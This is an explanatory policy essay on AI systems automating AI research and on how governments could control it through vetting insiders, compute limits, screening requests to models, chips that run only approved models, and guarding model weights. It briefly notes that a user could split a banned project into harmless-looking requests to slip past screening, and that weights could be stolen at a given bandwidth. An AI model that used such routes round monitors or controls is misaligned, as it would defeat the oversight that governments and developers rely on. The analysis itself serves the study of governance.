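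AI systems can also help make major discoveries. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. The proof was first 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

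This is strong evidence that a model can contribute to research at the highest level, though it doesn't show how much of the insight came from Alpöge. The problem also suited a model unusually well. It was already famous, so nobody needed good judgement to choose it, and a computer could check the answer. A new way to train models usually comes with no proof that it works, so someone has to test it by running it on chips.

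### What still depends on people

People still choose most of what the models work on. OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were mostly human, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's findings at the company by writing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

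METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

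Practical skill is uneven too. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Engineers used to need a large cluster to practise keeping a training run going, but now someone with a good model gets part of that skill without the practice. However, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents can hand in work that looks finished but contains serious mistakes. The user therefore has to know enough to notice them.

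### Whether specialists matter less or more

Controls on specialists become less effective if a person of modest skill can do a specialist's work with a capable model. A country that couldn't hire an engineer from a leading laboratory could run many copies of a model instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides a little evidence that a better model can replace human effort. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that adapts a trained model to a new use. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, and it did not compare novices with specialists. A better model might let novices catch up with specialists, or it might speed up both groups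 and leave the gap between them unchanged.

The argument also depends on people outside the leading companies being able to obtain capable models and afford to run them. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, those daily amounts come to $600,000 and $5.75 million. A rival state could easily pay this for a whole team, but a lone engineer probably couldn't.

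The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion, that a few specialists matter more than ever, at least for a time. The strongest models are unreleased, and hardly anyone outside the companies that built them can use them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from interviews and informal polls, so they may be far too high. But if they are even roughly right, a rule covering a few hundred people would affect much more research now than it would have in 2024. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Jakub Pachocki expects a handful of people eventually to do work that once took huge organisations, and he calls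 the result "extremely concentrated power".

In OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team to keep their coding agents for three months. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, a rival needs to recruit fewer specialists, but each of the six is harder to replace.

If insiders do matter more, the case for vetting strengthens more than the case for travel bans. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for a company in Hangzhou loses access to the models that made them so productive, but while still employed they could misuse or copy those models. A departing researcher would still know how the company uses AI to speed up its work, which seems valuable. McCandlish said Anthropic had withheld the details partly because they could give others "a roadmap".

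These insiders would lose their importance if companies released their best models, if somebody stole those models, or if models became good at choosing research directions themselves.

### How much compute limits research

A capable model is much less useful to someone with few chips if research requires large experiments. Limited compute might also explain why Anthropic's employees reported a twelvefold gain when the company's progress only doubled. Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes six days of human work and four days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the human work 12 times as fast, that work takes half a day and the whole project takes 4.5 days, which is only 2.2 times as fast. Speeding up the human work further could never bring the project below four days. The employees may also have overestimated their gains.

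Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute slows frontier research. METR saw no sign of a significant compute bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it received more information, according to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also has far more chips than nearly anyone else, so the finding is weak evidence about a group with a few hundred. In OpenAI's survey, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's members but only 30 percent of its compute, which suggests chips were the scarcer resource.

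The value of each control therefore depends on both compute and access to models.

| | Research needs many chips | Research needs few chips |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies hold the capable models | Controls on their staff and on chips can both work | Controls on their staff matter most, but one stolen copy could undo them |
| Anyone can download a capable model | Controls on chips matter most | Neither works well |

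### When a project no longer needs experts

Scher argues that most AI research needs both human experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems can do the research. Until then, a government can stop a project by denying it either one, but afterwards keeping experts away would not be enough.

Projects would also become easier to hide, even before AI replaced the experts completely. If each person had a 2 percent chance per year of exposing the project, the invented figure used earlier, a project with 200 people would have about a 1 in 180,000 chance of staying secret for three years. If agents let 5 people do the same work, that chance would rise to 74 percent.

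It may be hard to tell when the experts stop being necessary. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it is working towards an automated researcher by March 2028. But The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Pachocki and Sam Altman wrote in June that AI might do "a significant fraction" of the company's research in tandem with people by March 2028. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

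Automation would also give governments one advantage. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could record everything an agent did in a data centre without following anyone home or reading their private messages. The advantage is smaller while people and agents work together, because a record of the agent's work includes whatever its user typed.

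### Controls on models instead of people

If controls on people stopped working, governments would have to control the models that can do research. They could start by preventing companies from training them. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. This would avoid having to contain a dangerous model later. However, testers can't currently prove that a model lacks an ability, only that they failed to find it. The rule would probably also forbid new versions of the coding models that companies now sell.

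Governments could limit who may use existing models, as the US government briefly did with Anthropic's in June 2026. Someone would have to decide which users to trust, so this would bring back vetting. Another option is to build chips that run only approved models. Scher warns that the closest precedent, technology meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

Companies could have a program read each request to their models, along with the answer, and flag banned research. Many already screen for other forbidden uses. Scher expects that adding AI research to this screening would be fairly easy, but that proving to outside inspectors that it covered everything would be very hard. Telling banned requests from permitted ones would also be hard. The task in METR's pilot, speeding up a fine-tuning script, could be part of a banned project or could help a hospital adapt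 a model to its records. A careful user could also split a banned project into requests that each looked harmless.

Limits on access and use work only if nobody steals the model's weights. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. A thief could copy that much in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. If the company capped outgoing data at 10 megabits per second, the theft would take about nine days, giving security staff more time to notice. But training normally leaves copies on many machines, and Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state. A company that deleted a dangerous model also could not reliably prove to other countries that no copy remained.

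### What downloadable models already allow

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it, see what they use it for or stop them from removing its safeguards. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The sixteen H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. They could run only a small fraction of the agents that a leading company uses, but inspectors would probably never see them.

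How much this undercuts the controls depends on how far downloadable models are behind the frontier. Scher estimates that the knowledge available from the open-source community is perhaps several months behind. If downloadable models were seven months behind OpenAI's, they would have been about as good in October as OpenAI's agents were in March, when they completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. If that guess is right, a downloaded model is already a useful assistant for someone who can check its work, but it can't replace a specialist. With the same delay, anyone could download the equivalent of OpenAI's October agents by about May 2027.

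A lead of several months may be enough to justify guarding unreleased models if a government wants to stay ahead of a rival. If it wants to prevent dangerous AI everywhere, it has to act before anyone releases a model that can do the research by itself. It would need every company close to building one, including those in China, to keep the weights private.
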